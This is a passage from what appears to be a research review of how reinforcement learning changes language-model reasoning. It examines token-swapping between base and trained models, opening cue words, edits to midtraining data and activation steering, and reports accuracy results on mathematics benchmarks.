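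With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 tokens chosen by the base model, the limit on the total difference is 27, which is too high to guarantee similar responses. The actual difference is usually much smaller, because the models hardly differ at most of those 900 positions. The small number of tokens needed to reach the recovery rate is therefore more informative than the rate alone.

The extreme case of swapping tokens is to swap a whole response. For example, one model could write out its reasoning about which of two options a person will choose, and the other could read that reasoning and predict the choice. If the prediction improves, the gain came from the text, but the experiment cannot show which parts of the text mattered. Cross-sampling narrows the search to particular token positions.

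To test whether the positions matter, Meng and colleagues also replaced tokens at random positions, using the DAPO model on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose much more slowly with the number of replacements. But this count includes replacements that left the token unchanged, which are more common at random positions because the two models make nearly the same predictions at most positions. A stricter comparison would match the number of tokens that changed.

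The reverse results need a similar control. The base model's substitutes were mostly sensible, and many meant the same to a human reader as the tokens they replaced, yet accuracy fell steadily as more of them were used. The loss might come from removing the trained model's choices, or partly from interrupting its response with tokens it would rarely have chosen. Replacing the same tokens with the trained model's second choices would help separate these explanations.

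The swaps may also change response length. Dividing the number of swapped tokens by their share of the text gives a rough length of 3,600 tokens for the forward DAPO hybrids on AIME 2024 and 1,700 for the reverse ones. Some swapped tokens may therefore matter because they keep the model working on a problem.

In both directions, accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, but no small group of tokens produced the whole gain.

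### A larger model as the donor

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*. Their main base model was Qwen3-0.6B, but the donor was the reasoning-trained version of Qwen3-8B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. The experiment therefore measures how much a small model gains from a stronger one's help, rather than what reasoning training added to the small model.

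They first compared the two models on responses written by the base model. They measured disagreement at each position by cross-entropy, the sum of −P(v) × ln(Q(v)) over all tokens v, where P again belongs to the base model. A few positions accounted for most of the disagreement. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, averaged 0.936 over six mathematics benchmarks. It is 0 if every token contributes equally and approaches 1 if one token contributes everything. A value of 0.936 would result if 6.4% of the tokens shared all the disagreement equally and the others had none. The 1% of tokens with the highest disagreement clustered early, most often about 5% of the way through a response.

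Cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of disagreement because it equals KL(P ‖ Q) plus the base model's entropy. If both models gave "so", "then" and "wait" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, their JS divergence would be 0 but their cross-entropy would be 0.90. Shen and colleagues found that disagreement was highest where the base model was uncertain, but the formula alone would produce some of that pattern.

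They also sorted tokens into two classes. Planning tokens came from a list of words such as "first", "so", "but", "wait" and "check". Execution tokens were numbers, operators, variables and formatting symbols. Planning tokens made up 1.89% of the base model's text but 14.13% of the 1% of tokens with the highest disagreement, about 7.5 times the share. This ratio ranged from 3.7 on GSM8K to 17 on AIME 2025. A word list can show that words like "so" and "but" are common at these positions, but not that the model is planning there.

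For the intervention, the researchers used 500 GSM8K training problems to set a disagreement threshold that a chosen share of the base model's tokens, such as the top 3%, exceeded. During generation, the donor supplied the next token if the disagreement was above this threshold and several times higher than its average over the previous 64 tokens, and then the base model continued. The scores below are averages over the six benchmarks, with eight sampled responses per problem.

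| System | Tokens from the 8B donor | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | none | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, hybrid | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, hybrid | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning-trained | none | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | none | 30.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, hybrid | about 6% | 43.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, hybrid | about 16% | 62.1% | 83.8% |
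| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning-trained | none | 64.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning-trained (donor) | all | 78.1% | 87.3% |

With 7% to 8% of its tokens from the donor, the 0.6B hybrid reached the pass@8 of the reasoning-trained 0.6B model. Shen and colleagues report that the two 0.6B hybrids recovered 91% and 157% of the pass@8 gap to that model. In accuracy, they recovered 53% and 130% of the gap to the same model, and about 25% and 60% of the gap to the donor. Recovery can reach 157% only because the donor is much better than the reasoning-trained 0.6B model.

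Of the donor's tokens that could be classified, 33.3% were planning tokens and 66.7% were numbers, operators and symbols. The researchers compare the 33.3% with 1.9% in ordinary base-model text and conclude that the donor mainly corrects planning. But the comparison also reflects a difference in style between the two models, and most of the classified tokens were not planning tokens. A digit from the 8B donor may be the result of a calculation that the 0.6B model would have got wrong.

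The choice of positions mattered in this experiment. Replacing about 4% of tokens at high-disagreement positions gave the 0.6B hybrid an accuracy of 29.1%. Replacing 25% of tokens at random positions gave only 26.4%, and using an opening from the donor equal to 25% of the length of the donor's own response gave 25.7%. At the 13% setting, the hybrid solved 152 of 400 problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and failed only 3 that the base model had solved. At the 6% setting, however, the 1.7B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.4% to 72.0%.

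Shen and colleagues also tested 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, each with four answer options. With about 5% of tokens from the donor, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 37.1% and pass@8 from 78% to 88%. The pass@8 scores mean little, because eight random guesses would include the right answer about 90% of the time. The rise in accuracy is more informative, but the base score was slightly below chance.

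One of their experiments does use a donor of the same size, pairing the base model Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled counterpart, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Accuracy rose from 4.6% to 12.0% with about 3% of tokens from the donor, to 38.0% with 12% and to 55.4% with 20%. The donor alone scored 64.8%, so these swaps recovered about 12%, 55% and 84% of the gap. This pair needed a much larger share of donor tokens than the RL-trained Qwen pairs of Meng and colleagues. That fits the finding that imitation changes predictions at more positions than RL does, though the two teams used different tests and rules for choosing positions.

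### Choosing positions by the base model's uncertainty

Cross-sampling uses the trained model to choose both the positions and the replacement tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used it only to choose the tokens, inserting the trained model's preferred token wherever the base model's entropy was above 1.2, about as uncertain as an even choice among three tokens. This matched the trained model's score for a 7B model trained with GRPO, came close for a model trained with PPO, and improved substantially on the base model for other pairs. The procedure affected between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens.

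Shen and colleagues tried the same idea with their 8B donor. When they chose positions by the 0.6B model's entropy, the hybrid reached 65.8% accuracy with about 8% of tokens from the donor. When they chose positions by cross-entropy, it reached only 52.4%, with about 13% of tokens from the donor. They present the entropy rule as an alternative that needs less compute, but in this comparison it also gave higher accuracy. High disagreement between the models is therefore not necessarily the best guide to which tokens matter.

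These results suggest that a base model's own probabilities already show where help would be useful. Because the trained model supplied every inserted token, they leave open whether the base model could make the right choice there. If the base model samples its tokens, inserting the trained model's top choice also removes some randomness at the most uncertain positions. A useful control would insert the base model's own top choice at the same positions and measure how much of the gain remains.

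### Training on only some of the tokens

If a few uncertain positions matter most, RL might work as well when it learns from those tokens alone. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested this by changing which tokens contribute to the updates in DAPO. In each batch, only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy counted, and the algorithm ignored the rest. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

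| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32B model scored 56.7% instead of 45.6%. The 8B model did much worse when it learned only from the other 80% of tokens than when it learned from all of them. The researchers think high-entropy tokens work better because training on them keeps the model exploring different continuations for longer. These tokens also had an advantage in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, but the researchers consider that result less convincing because the scores were so low.

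The way updates work partly explains this result. When a model samples a token to which it gave a probability of 99.9%, that probability can rise almost no further, and the token contributes only a tiny gradient (the signal that tells the algorithm how to change the weights). About half the tokens in the Qwen3-8B responses had an entropy below 0.01, so leaving them out should make little difference. The experiment does not show that training changes only the high-entropy tokens, because all tokens depend on the same weights and an update based on one position can alter predictions at any other.

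Meng and colleagues tried a related change on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving tokens more or less weight according to how much recent updates had altered the model's predictions at those positions. Ordinary DAPO averaged 42.5% over three mathematics tests. The average rose to 45.1% with more weight on the positions that had changed most, and to 44.9% with more weight on those that had changed least. If only the positions that training changes most were worth learning from, emphasising the least-changed positions should have done worse than ordinary DAPO.

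## How much of the gain is set by the first words of the response?

Because base and RL-trained models differ most at the start of a response, a few opening words could produce much of the gain in accuracy. Two studies from October 2026 tested this by fixing the base model's first words and letting it write the rest. Wang and colleagues found that the base model matched RL-trained models on MATH-500 when its first two tokens were fixed. Zhang and colleagues found that fixing one opening word closed only about a third of the gap on AIME problems, and that the trained model's later choices mattered more.

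### Finding an effective opening

Wang and colleagues started by observing that the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B's ordinary responses varied with how they began. The prompt ended with an instruction about where to put the answer, and the base model usually began by adding a full stop to that instruction. Responses were correct 71.6% of the time when a blank line came next, but only 24.8% of the time when a single line break did. Problem difficulty does not explain the gap, because responses with the blank line also did much better than other responses to the same problem.

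To test whether the opening caused the difference, the researchers used prefilling. They supplied the first tokens and let the model generate the rest, without changing its weights. The probability of a whole response is a product of two factors:

P(opening and continuation) = P(opening) × P(continuation, given the opening)

RL could raise accuracy by changing either factor. Prefilling sets the opening and leaves the second factor unchanged, so it shows how much a better opening alone can raise accuracy.

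The researchers call an effective opening a token cue. They searched for one as follows:

1. Beam search, which extends only the most probable partial texts at each step, collects 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model is likely to produce. The probabilities are averages over 30 MATH training problems.
2. The base model writes 16 responses to each problem from each opening.
3. A program computes the entropy of the final answers, which is lower the more they agree. It discards openings that leave many more responses without an answer.
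4. The opening with the lowest average entropy becomes the cue for all test problems.

This search chooses a cue by the agreement among a model's answers and never uses the correct answers. Agreement is an imperfect substitute, since a model can give the same wrong answer 16 times, but it worked well for Olmo-3-7B. When the researchers tried 500 two-token openings on MATH-500, the chosen cue scored within 1.1 points of the best. That cue was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, the chosen cue was "Alright" followed by a comma.

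### Accuracy with a fixed opening

The table gives pass@1 over 32 responses per problem, with a limit of 31,744 tokens. AMC 23 and OlympiadBench are also sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Base model | Test | No cue | With cue | RL-trained | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
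| Olmo-3-7B | OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 70% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | AMC 23 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 103% |
| Qwen3-14B | OlympiadBench | 34.3% | 51.4% | 50.4% | 106% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 96% |

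For Qwen3-14B, the cue recovered roughly the whole gain on every mathematics test. For Olmo-3-7B, it recovered roughly the whole gain on MATH-500 but only about half on AIME 2024. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the cue raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy from 50.2% to 69.8% but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 86.3% to 82.6%.

The cue mainly made Olmo-3-7B more reliable. The model solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without the cue, and 95.4% with it. Some of the extra reliability came from avoiding responses that barely attempted the problem. After a single line break, the uncued model's most common next words were "Answer" and "Problem". Responses that continued with "Answer" were correct 14% of the time, compared with 1% for "Problem". One example of a "Problem" response restates the task and lists steps without calculating the result.

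Even with four solved examples in the prompt, the cue raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 38.8% to 67.5% and Qwen3-14B's from 52.3% to 83.0%. The examples already showed the models where to put their answers, so the cue did more than that.

Openings containing random tokens worked much less well for Olmo-3-7B than its cue. Wang and colleagues tried ten of them, and the model scored between 27% and 47%. Either half of the cue was nearly sufficient. With only the full stop and blank line, the model scored 76.6%, because it usually went on to write "Okay". With only "Okay", it scored 74.9%.

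The effect also depends on the model. None of the tested openings helped Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote full solutions without a cue, gained only 2 to 3 points from the best openings and lost accuracy with "Okay".

### What RL does to the opening

Wang and colleagues then trained both base models with GRPO for 300 steps on MATH problems. The probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. The KL divergence between the models before and after training, measured on the same text, was highest at the first two tokens and small afterwards.

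Small later differences could still add up over thousands of tokens. To test this, the researchers had one version of Olmo-3-7B write the opening and the other write the rest. They defined the opening as everything up to the first blank line, plus the next two tokens.

| Opening | Continuation | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL-trained | 43.7% |
| RL-trained | Base | 77.7% |
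| RL-trained | RL-trained | 75.1% |

Switching the opening changed accuracy by more than 30 points, while switching the model that wrote the rest of the response changed it by about 2. This is the strongest evidence in the study that RL's gain on MATH-500 came from the opening. However, the RL-trained model's low score after a base opening may partly reflect how the researchers defined an opening. A base response can state a final answer before its first blank line, which leaves the trained model little to improve.

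In another test, they edited a single matrix in the last layer to give the cue a probability of 95%. Both base models then scored about as well as they had with prefilling, even though they had not been rewarded for correct answers. The researchers also ran RL with the cue already in place. With the cue alone, Olmo-3-7B scored about as well as it did after 100 steps of ordinary RL, and Qwen3-14B about as well as it did after 50. Further training with the cue added little.

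After RL, a model can depend on its training prompt to open a response well. The larger Olmo-3-32B, after RL, scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with its training prompt, and the cue made no difference. With a different prompt it scored 54.3%, and the cue raised this to 92.4%. The trained model could still solve these problems, but with the unfamiliar prompt it often didn't start the right way.

### Length and position

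The gain from the cue does not seem to come from longer responses alone. The cue increased Olmo-3-7B's average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to responses about twice as long as those with the cue and still scored below the model without a cue. Wang and colleagues also cut off all responses at the same length and graded only the text before the cut. The cue gave higher accuracy at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

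Olmo-3-7B could make up for a missing cue by writing several responses and having a program take the most common answer. It needed nine uncued responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single cued response.

Inserting "Okay" only helps near the start of the response. Accuracy was 69% to 71% when the researchers inserted it at the beginning of the first or second paragraph, but 23% to 30% at the third to sixth, lower than the 38% without any insertion. Late insertions probably fail because the model has often settled on an approach or an answer by then. At every position, "Okay" made the model's internal states more similar to those it had when reading reasoning text, but the change soon faded after a late insertion.

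### Turning "chicken" into a cue

"Okay" contains no advice about mathematics, so its effect must come from training. Olmo 3's midtraining data contains solutions written by reasoning-trained models such as QwQ, and "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. To find out whether this association gives a word its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated part of midtraining on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens:

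- The original text.
- A renamed version, with "chicken" in place of every "okay".
- A redirected version, which also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents.

All three runs started from the same checkpoint and used the data in the same order. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with each word placed after a blank line.

| Opening word | Original | Renamed | Redirected |
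|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

When its response began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data invented a problem about chicken nuggets instead of factoring the expression in the question. After the renaming, it continued with "so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. The scores are low partly because this training covered only a tenth of the usual midtraining. With the renaming applied to the full 100 billion tokens, the model scored 76.9% when starting with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for a model trained on unedited text.

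"Okay" still worked after the renaming because the edit affected only the midtraining data. The model had already learned from a much larger body of pretraining text, and the cue improved its accuracy even before midtraining. The edit did make the model much less likely to choose "Okay" on its own, lowering the word's probability after the blank line from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. But when the researchers supplied the word, the model continued as before, with a comma and then "let's" or "so". Training can therefore change how likely a model is to use a cue without changing what the cue does.

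The researchers could remove the effect of "Okay" only by giving the word a new association, after which it led the model to write an unrelated question and answer. "Hmm" kept its effect throughout, although it opened only 13 of about 149,000 traces. A word evidently does not need many examples of its own to have this effect, perhaps because the model treats it like other words that begin an informal train of thought.

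Accuracy without any cue also rose after the edits, from 13.8% to 23.3% and 26.7%. The edited models began more of their responses with a solution, but Wang and colleagues did not establish that this caused the rise. The rise cannot explain the change in the "Chicken" score, which went from far below the uncued score to well above it.

The pattern also appeared when the researchers changed "Alright" to "Duck", and in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. It extended to instructions in the prompt. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the midtraining data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" gave 16.5% on MATH-500, up from 6.4%, while "Think step by step" gave 14.9%.

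These experiments show that training data can make an arbitrary word trigger reasoning. They support the elicitation account for Olmo-3-7B, but this base model had already learned to imitate text from reasoning-trained models during midtraining, when the cue became more effective. A base model without such data may have much less reasoning ability to elicit. The failure to find a cue for Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

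### Borrowing tokens throughout the response

Zhang and colleagues compared the opening with the rest of the response. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The trained model nearly always began "Alright, I have this problem" and used "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

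The first experiment tested whether the base model could match RL without any help. It used power sampling, which favours responses the base model already finds probable. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which is 18% to 27% of RL's gain. On AIME, it didn't consistently help. Qwen3-4B improved on the 2025 problems but not on those from 2024, and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on both. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses without a final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%, so it might do better with a different limit or settings.

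Their main experiment used a procedure called RL-REPLACE, which resembles the forward cross-sampling in *Sparse but Critical* but needs no divergence threshold. At each step, a program compares the two models' most probable next tokens. If they differ, it adds the RL-trained model's top choice. If they are the same, it samples a token from the base model at temperature 0.6. The researchers also tested parts of the procedure separately:

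| System | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Recovery rate (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% | 35% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 35.00% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top choice at disagreement positions | 14.74% | 36.67% | 51% |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.44% | 43.33% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% | 100% |

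The 95% confidence interval for RL-REPLACE's recovery rate is 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH-500, the recovery rates were 106.6% for Qwen3-4B, 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the responses were long, so that meant roughly 250 replacements in each. The replacements also lengthened the responses, from an average of 3,248 tokens with the base model alone to 6,217 with RL-REPLACE, close to the trained model's 6,504.

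### The opening compared with later choices

Every RL-REPLACE response on AIME began with "Alright". In 43% of them, the base model's top choice for the first token was "Assistant", which suggests that it was about to continue the chat template instead of answering. Some of the benefit of "Alright" may therefore come from repairing the format.

The later replacements added 5.2 points to the score from "Alright" alone (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6). This is 56% of the gain from RL, compared with 35% for the opening. Zhang and colleagues did not test the later replacements without "Alright", so these replacements might help less after a different opening.

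The 35% figure is also less certain than it looks, because the base model's accuracy on these problems varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and the opening added only 3.2 points. Adding "I" to the opening, as the trained model usually does, cut the recovery rate to 17%. The evidence for a modest effect of the opening on AIME is stronger than the evidence for an exact share of the gain.

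Most of the benefit of the later replacements depends on which token the trained model prefers. At a disagreement position, RL-REPLACE both stops sampling at random and takes the trained model's token. Taking the base model's own top choice instead, which removes only the randomness, added 1.5 points to the opening's score, while RL-REPLACE added 5.2. The experiments that chose positions by the base model's entropy lacked this control.

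Finding the positions is much easier than choosing the tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared the 10% of positions with the highest KL divergence with the rest. When one position was picked at random from each group, the base model was more uncertain at the high-divergence position about 95% of the time. But when they applied power sampling only where an uncertainty-based predictor expected high divergence, accuracy was 9.8%, no better than ordinary sampling.

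### Forcing the model to write "Wait"

The trained model often uses "Wait", which suggests that the later gain may come from RL teaching the model to stop and check its work. This happens in one AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two families of solutions, with 51 and 67 pairs. The base model never gave the correct answer in 16 attempts. In an RL-REPLACE response, after the total of 118, the trained model supplied "Wait" where the base model would have started a new heading. The text that followed, mostly written by the base model, corrected the total to 117 because both families contain (0, 0).

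Zhang and colleagues tested whether the word alone was enough by inserting it according to fixed rules, without using the trained model. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model started a heading straight after a formula. Another forced "Re", the beginning of words such as "Re-examining", at similar points.

| Rule | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Force "Wait" | 4.48% | 20.83% |
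| Force "Re" | 4.32% | 10.83% |
| Force both | 2.29% | 8.33% |

Making "Re" more probable without forcing it lowered pass@1 to about 8.5%, a change small enough to be noise. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable next tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Responses that were already going wrong may have triggered more insertions, but the drop in overall accuracy shows that the rule did harm.

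A heading after a formula often marks an ordinary transition, and a forced pause there can interrupt a correct solution. The trained model writes "Wait" at points that depend on what the response has already established. These results rule out the simple rules the researchers tried, but not the idea that RL teaches a model when to check. An experimenter could test that idea by keeping only the reflective words among the trained model's replacements.

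Most replacements looked nothing like a check. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct RL-REPLACE responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. They contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text:

| Type of replacement | Share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words, including paraphrases | 74.7% |
| Mathematical formatting | 11.8% |
| Adding or removing "I" or "we" | 4.8% |
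| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Openings and pauses, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Headings | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| "Re" | 0.5% |

These shares don't show which replacements raised accuracy, because the researchers did not remove each type separately. Swapping "perhaps" for "maybe" probably changes little, while one "Wait" or one corrected number can change the answer, so the useful replacements could be a small part of the total.

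### More attempts per problem

RL made the responses to each problem much more alike. Among 16 responses, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (defined here as the first 300 characters), the RL-trained model 3.2 and RL-REPLACE 9.7. More varied responses give a model more chances to solve a problem at least once, so Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test with up to 256 attempts:

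| Attempts per problem | Base | RL-trained | RL-REPLACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, RL-REPLACE led the RL-trained model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). It led the base model by 5.9 points, but the true difference could be zero (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 10.7). The pattern was similar for Qwen3-8B, where RL-REPLACE scored 72.5%, the RL-trained model 66.8% and the base model 68.3%.

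When the trained model wrote 92% of the responses and the base model wrote the other 8%, pass@1 was almost the same as with RL-REPLACE, which combines the two models within each response. At 256 attempts, however, this mixture solved 61.45% of the problems, 6.05 points fewer than RL-REPLACE (interval 0.9 to 11.0). RL-REPLACE used more compute, because both models had to run for every token.

The trained model makes useful choices, but its solutions are less varied. This result shows that a base model can use many of those choices and still produce varied solutions. It doesn't show that RL created solutions the base model couldn't reach, because the hybrid uses both models and 256 attempts can't cover everything either model could write.

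### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main base models | Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B |
| Main test of the opening | MATH-500 | AIME 2022–2025 |
| RL-trained models | Released Olmo model; Qwen3-14B trained on MATH | Qwen3-4B trained on DAPO-Math-17k |
| Token limit | 31,744 | 8,192 |
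| Choice of cue | Search using the base model | The RL-trained model's usual first word |
| Prompt | Plain text | Chat template |

More of the gain may depend on later tokens when problems are harder. Olmo-3-7B's results fit this explanation, since the cue recovered about half of the gain on AIME 2024 but all of it on MATH-500. The gradual rise in accuracy during cross-sampling on AIME fits it too. But the cue recovered the full gain on AIME for Qwen3-14B, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

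The RL run may also matter. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on MATH, whose problems are mostly easier than AIME's, and a run on harder problems could teach the model more useful choices after the opening. Different runs can also favour different openings. Both groups trained Qwen3-4B, but in one run RL mainly promoted responses beginning with "To", while in the other the model came to begin its responses with "Alright".

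The two studies also used different cues. For Qwen3-4B, the search by Wang and colleagues selected "To determine", and "Alright" was not among the 20 candidates. Zhang and colleagues did not test "To determine", so a better opening might have recovered more than 35%. But there may have been little room for improvement, because "To" was already the base model's most likely first token in about half of the responses.

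The limit of 8,192 tokens could bias the result in either direction, since it may be too short for the trained model or for a base model that deliberates after a cue. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B's cue helped even with a limit of 1,000 tokens, but AIME solutions are usually longer.

The scores for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 suggest that the prompt matters as well. Wang and colleagues used a plain prompt and measured 54.9% for the base model, 71.5% with the cue and 75.4% after RL, a recovery rate of 81%. Zhang and colleagues used a chat template and measured 71.1% for the same base model without any cue, and 84.4% after their RL run. The cue in the first study therefore only raised the model to about the score it had in the second study without a cue. If the chat template already prevents many bad openings, a cue has fewer to fix, and a stronger RL run widens the remaining gap.

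Zhang and colleagues cite the cue study but do not test why their result differs. No later experiment appears to have separated these explanations. An experiment could do so by swapping only the openings of responses between a single base model and both RL-trained versions of it on MATH-500 and AIME, with the same prompts and token limits for every combination.

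## Can steering a base model's activations reproduce the trained model's reasoning?

Researchers can change a base model's activations instead of inserting tokens into its response, so the model still generates every token. Venhoff and colleagues did this with nine pairs of models, using at most 15 steering vectors per pair. They report that steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap to RL-trained models, but only about 11% of the gap to distilled ones. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it could already carry out, while distillation teaches it new steps.

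Venhoff and colleagues call their method constructive model diffing. They try to rebuild the difference between two models from parts that people can understand, then measure how much of the accuracy gap the rebuilt version closes. Many other comparisons search for internal features that one model has and the other lacks. Venhoff and colleagues divide the difference into reasoning mechanisms, which are operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and a reasoning heuristic, which determines when to use each mechanism.

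### Sorting sentences into categories

The researchers first listed the mechanisms each trained model uses, deriving the list from the model's activations rather than writing it by hand. Each trained model answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The researchers then averaged the token activations within each sentence of the responses to get one vector per sentence. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, 12,102 questions produced 430,122 sentences.

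They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few learned features:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the sentence's vector, z is a list with one score per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the largest scores (three in the October version) and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make x̂ as close to x as possible.

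SAEs usually have far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Venhoff and colleagues tried only 5 to 50 features, and their final SAEs had 5 to 15. With so few features, each one has to capture a broad difference between sentences, so they treat the features as categories of reasoning.

A language model named each category after seeing the 100 sentences that activated its feature most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same category. The categories for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B include "Planning Next Steps", "Drawing Conclusions" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps" (for example, "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?"). Language-model graders checked whether the descriptions were clear enough to sort sentences by and whether the categories were distinct. For ORZ-7B, 14 of the 15 category names matched labels written by people.

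An SAE can learn different features from different random starting values, so the researchers trained the ORZ-7B SAE five times and paired up features from different runs. They counted a pair as matching if the cosine similarity of its two vectors was above 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. On average, 93.3% of features matched, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

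This result is convincing only if different features within one SAE are much less similar than the matched pairs. In the October version, the researchers reported cosine similarities near 1 between the features of a single SAE. If the features of the ORZ-7B SAE were also that similar, many pairs would pass the 0.7 threshold by chance.

Even a stable category may not correspond to a reasoning step, because an SAE learns whatever varies most between sentences, including phrasing. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that such features need not affect the model's behaviour, so they trained new steering vectors in the base model instead of using the SAE's own.

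### Training the steering vectors

In the 2026 version of the study, the training of these category vectors had four steps:

1. The trained model writes responses to a varied set of questions. The researchers cut off each response at 2,048 tokens.
2. The base model reads the same responses, and a program records the disagreement positions.
3. At each of these positions, the SAE reads the trained model's activations. The feature with the highest score gives the position its category.
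4. An optimiser adjusts one vector per category, along with a small network that sets the steering strength. The base model's own weights stay fixed.

At a position with category k, steering changes the residual stream h of the base model at one layer:

h ← h + c × v_k

Here v_k is the category's vector and c is the strength. The optimiser minimises −ln(p), where p is the probability that the steered base model gives to the trained model's next token. This loss is about 3.0 when p is 5% and about 0.7 when p is 50%.

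The researchers steered at about 37% of the model's depth, around layer 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. For each pair of models, they trained three sets of vectors and reported tests using only the set that recovered most of the gap on a separate group of problems.

The final loss was much lower for the RL-trained ORZ models than for the distilled models, with QwQ-32B in between. Venhoff and colleagues present this as independent evidence that RL uses mechanisms the base model already has. However, the loss may already have been lower before steering, because RL-trained models mostly prefer tokens that the base model ranks highly. The reduction in loss would therefore be more informative than its final value. The evidence is also not fully independent of the accuracy results, since both come from the same vectors.

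### One disagreement position, step by step

The program generates a response by running both models on the same text. In the following invented example, the response so far ends with the solution to an equation, "so x = 4."

1. The base model's top choice for the next token is "Therefore", and the trained model's is "Let". If they had agreed, the program would have added the shared token without steering.
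2. The SAE reads the trained model's activations at this position. It gives calculation a score of 0.4, conclusions 0.9 and checking 2.1.
3. The program selects the checking vector because checking has the highest score. The small network sets the strength to 0.6.
4. The program adds 0.6 times the checking vector to the base model's residual stream. The remaining layers process the altered stream, and the probability of "Let" rises from 20% to 55%.
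5. The base model writes "Let". Both models now agree on the next few tokens, so it continues with "'s check by substituting" without steering.

The trained model only selects one of at most 15 categories, whereas in cross-sampling it could supply any token in its vocabulary. The steered base model then chooses the token itself, and may choose one that neither model originally preferred. If this is enough to close much of the gap, the useful changes at disagreement positions follow a small number of patterns.

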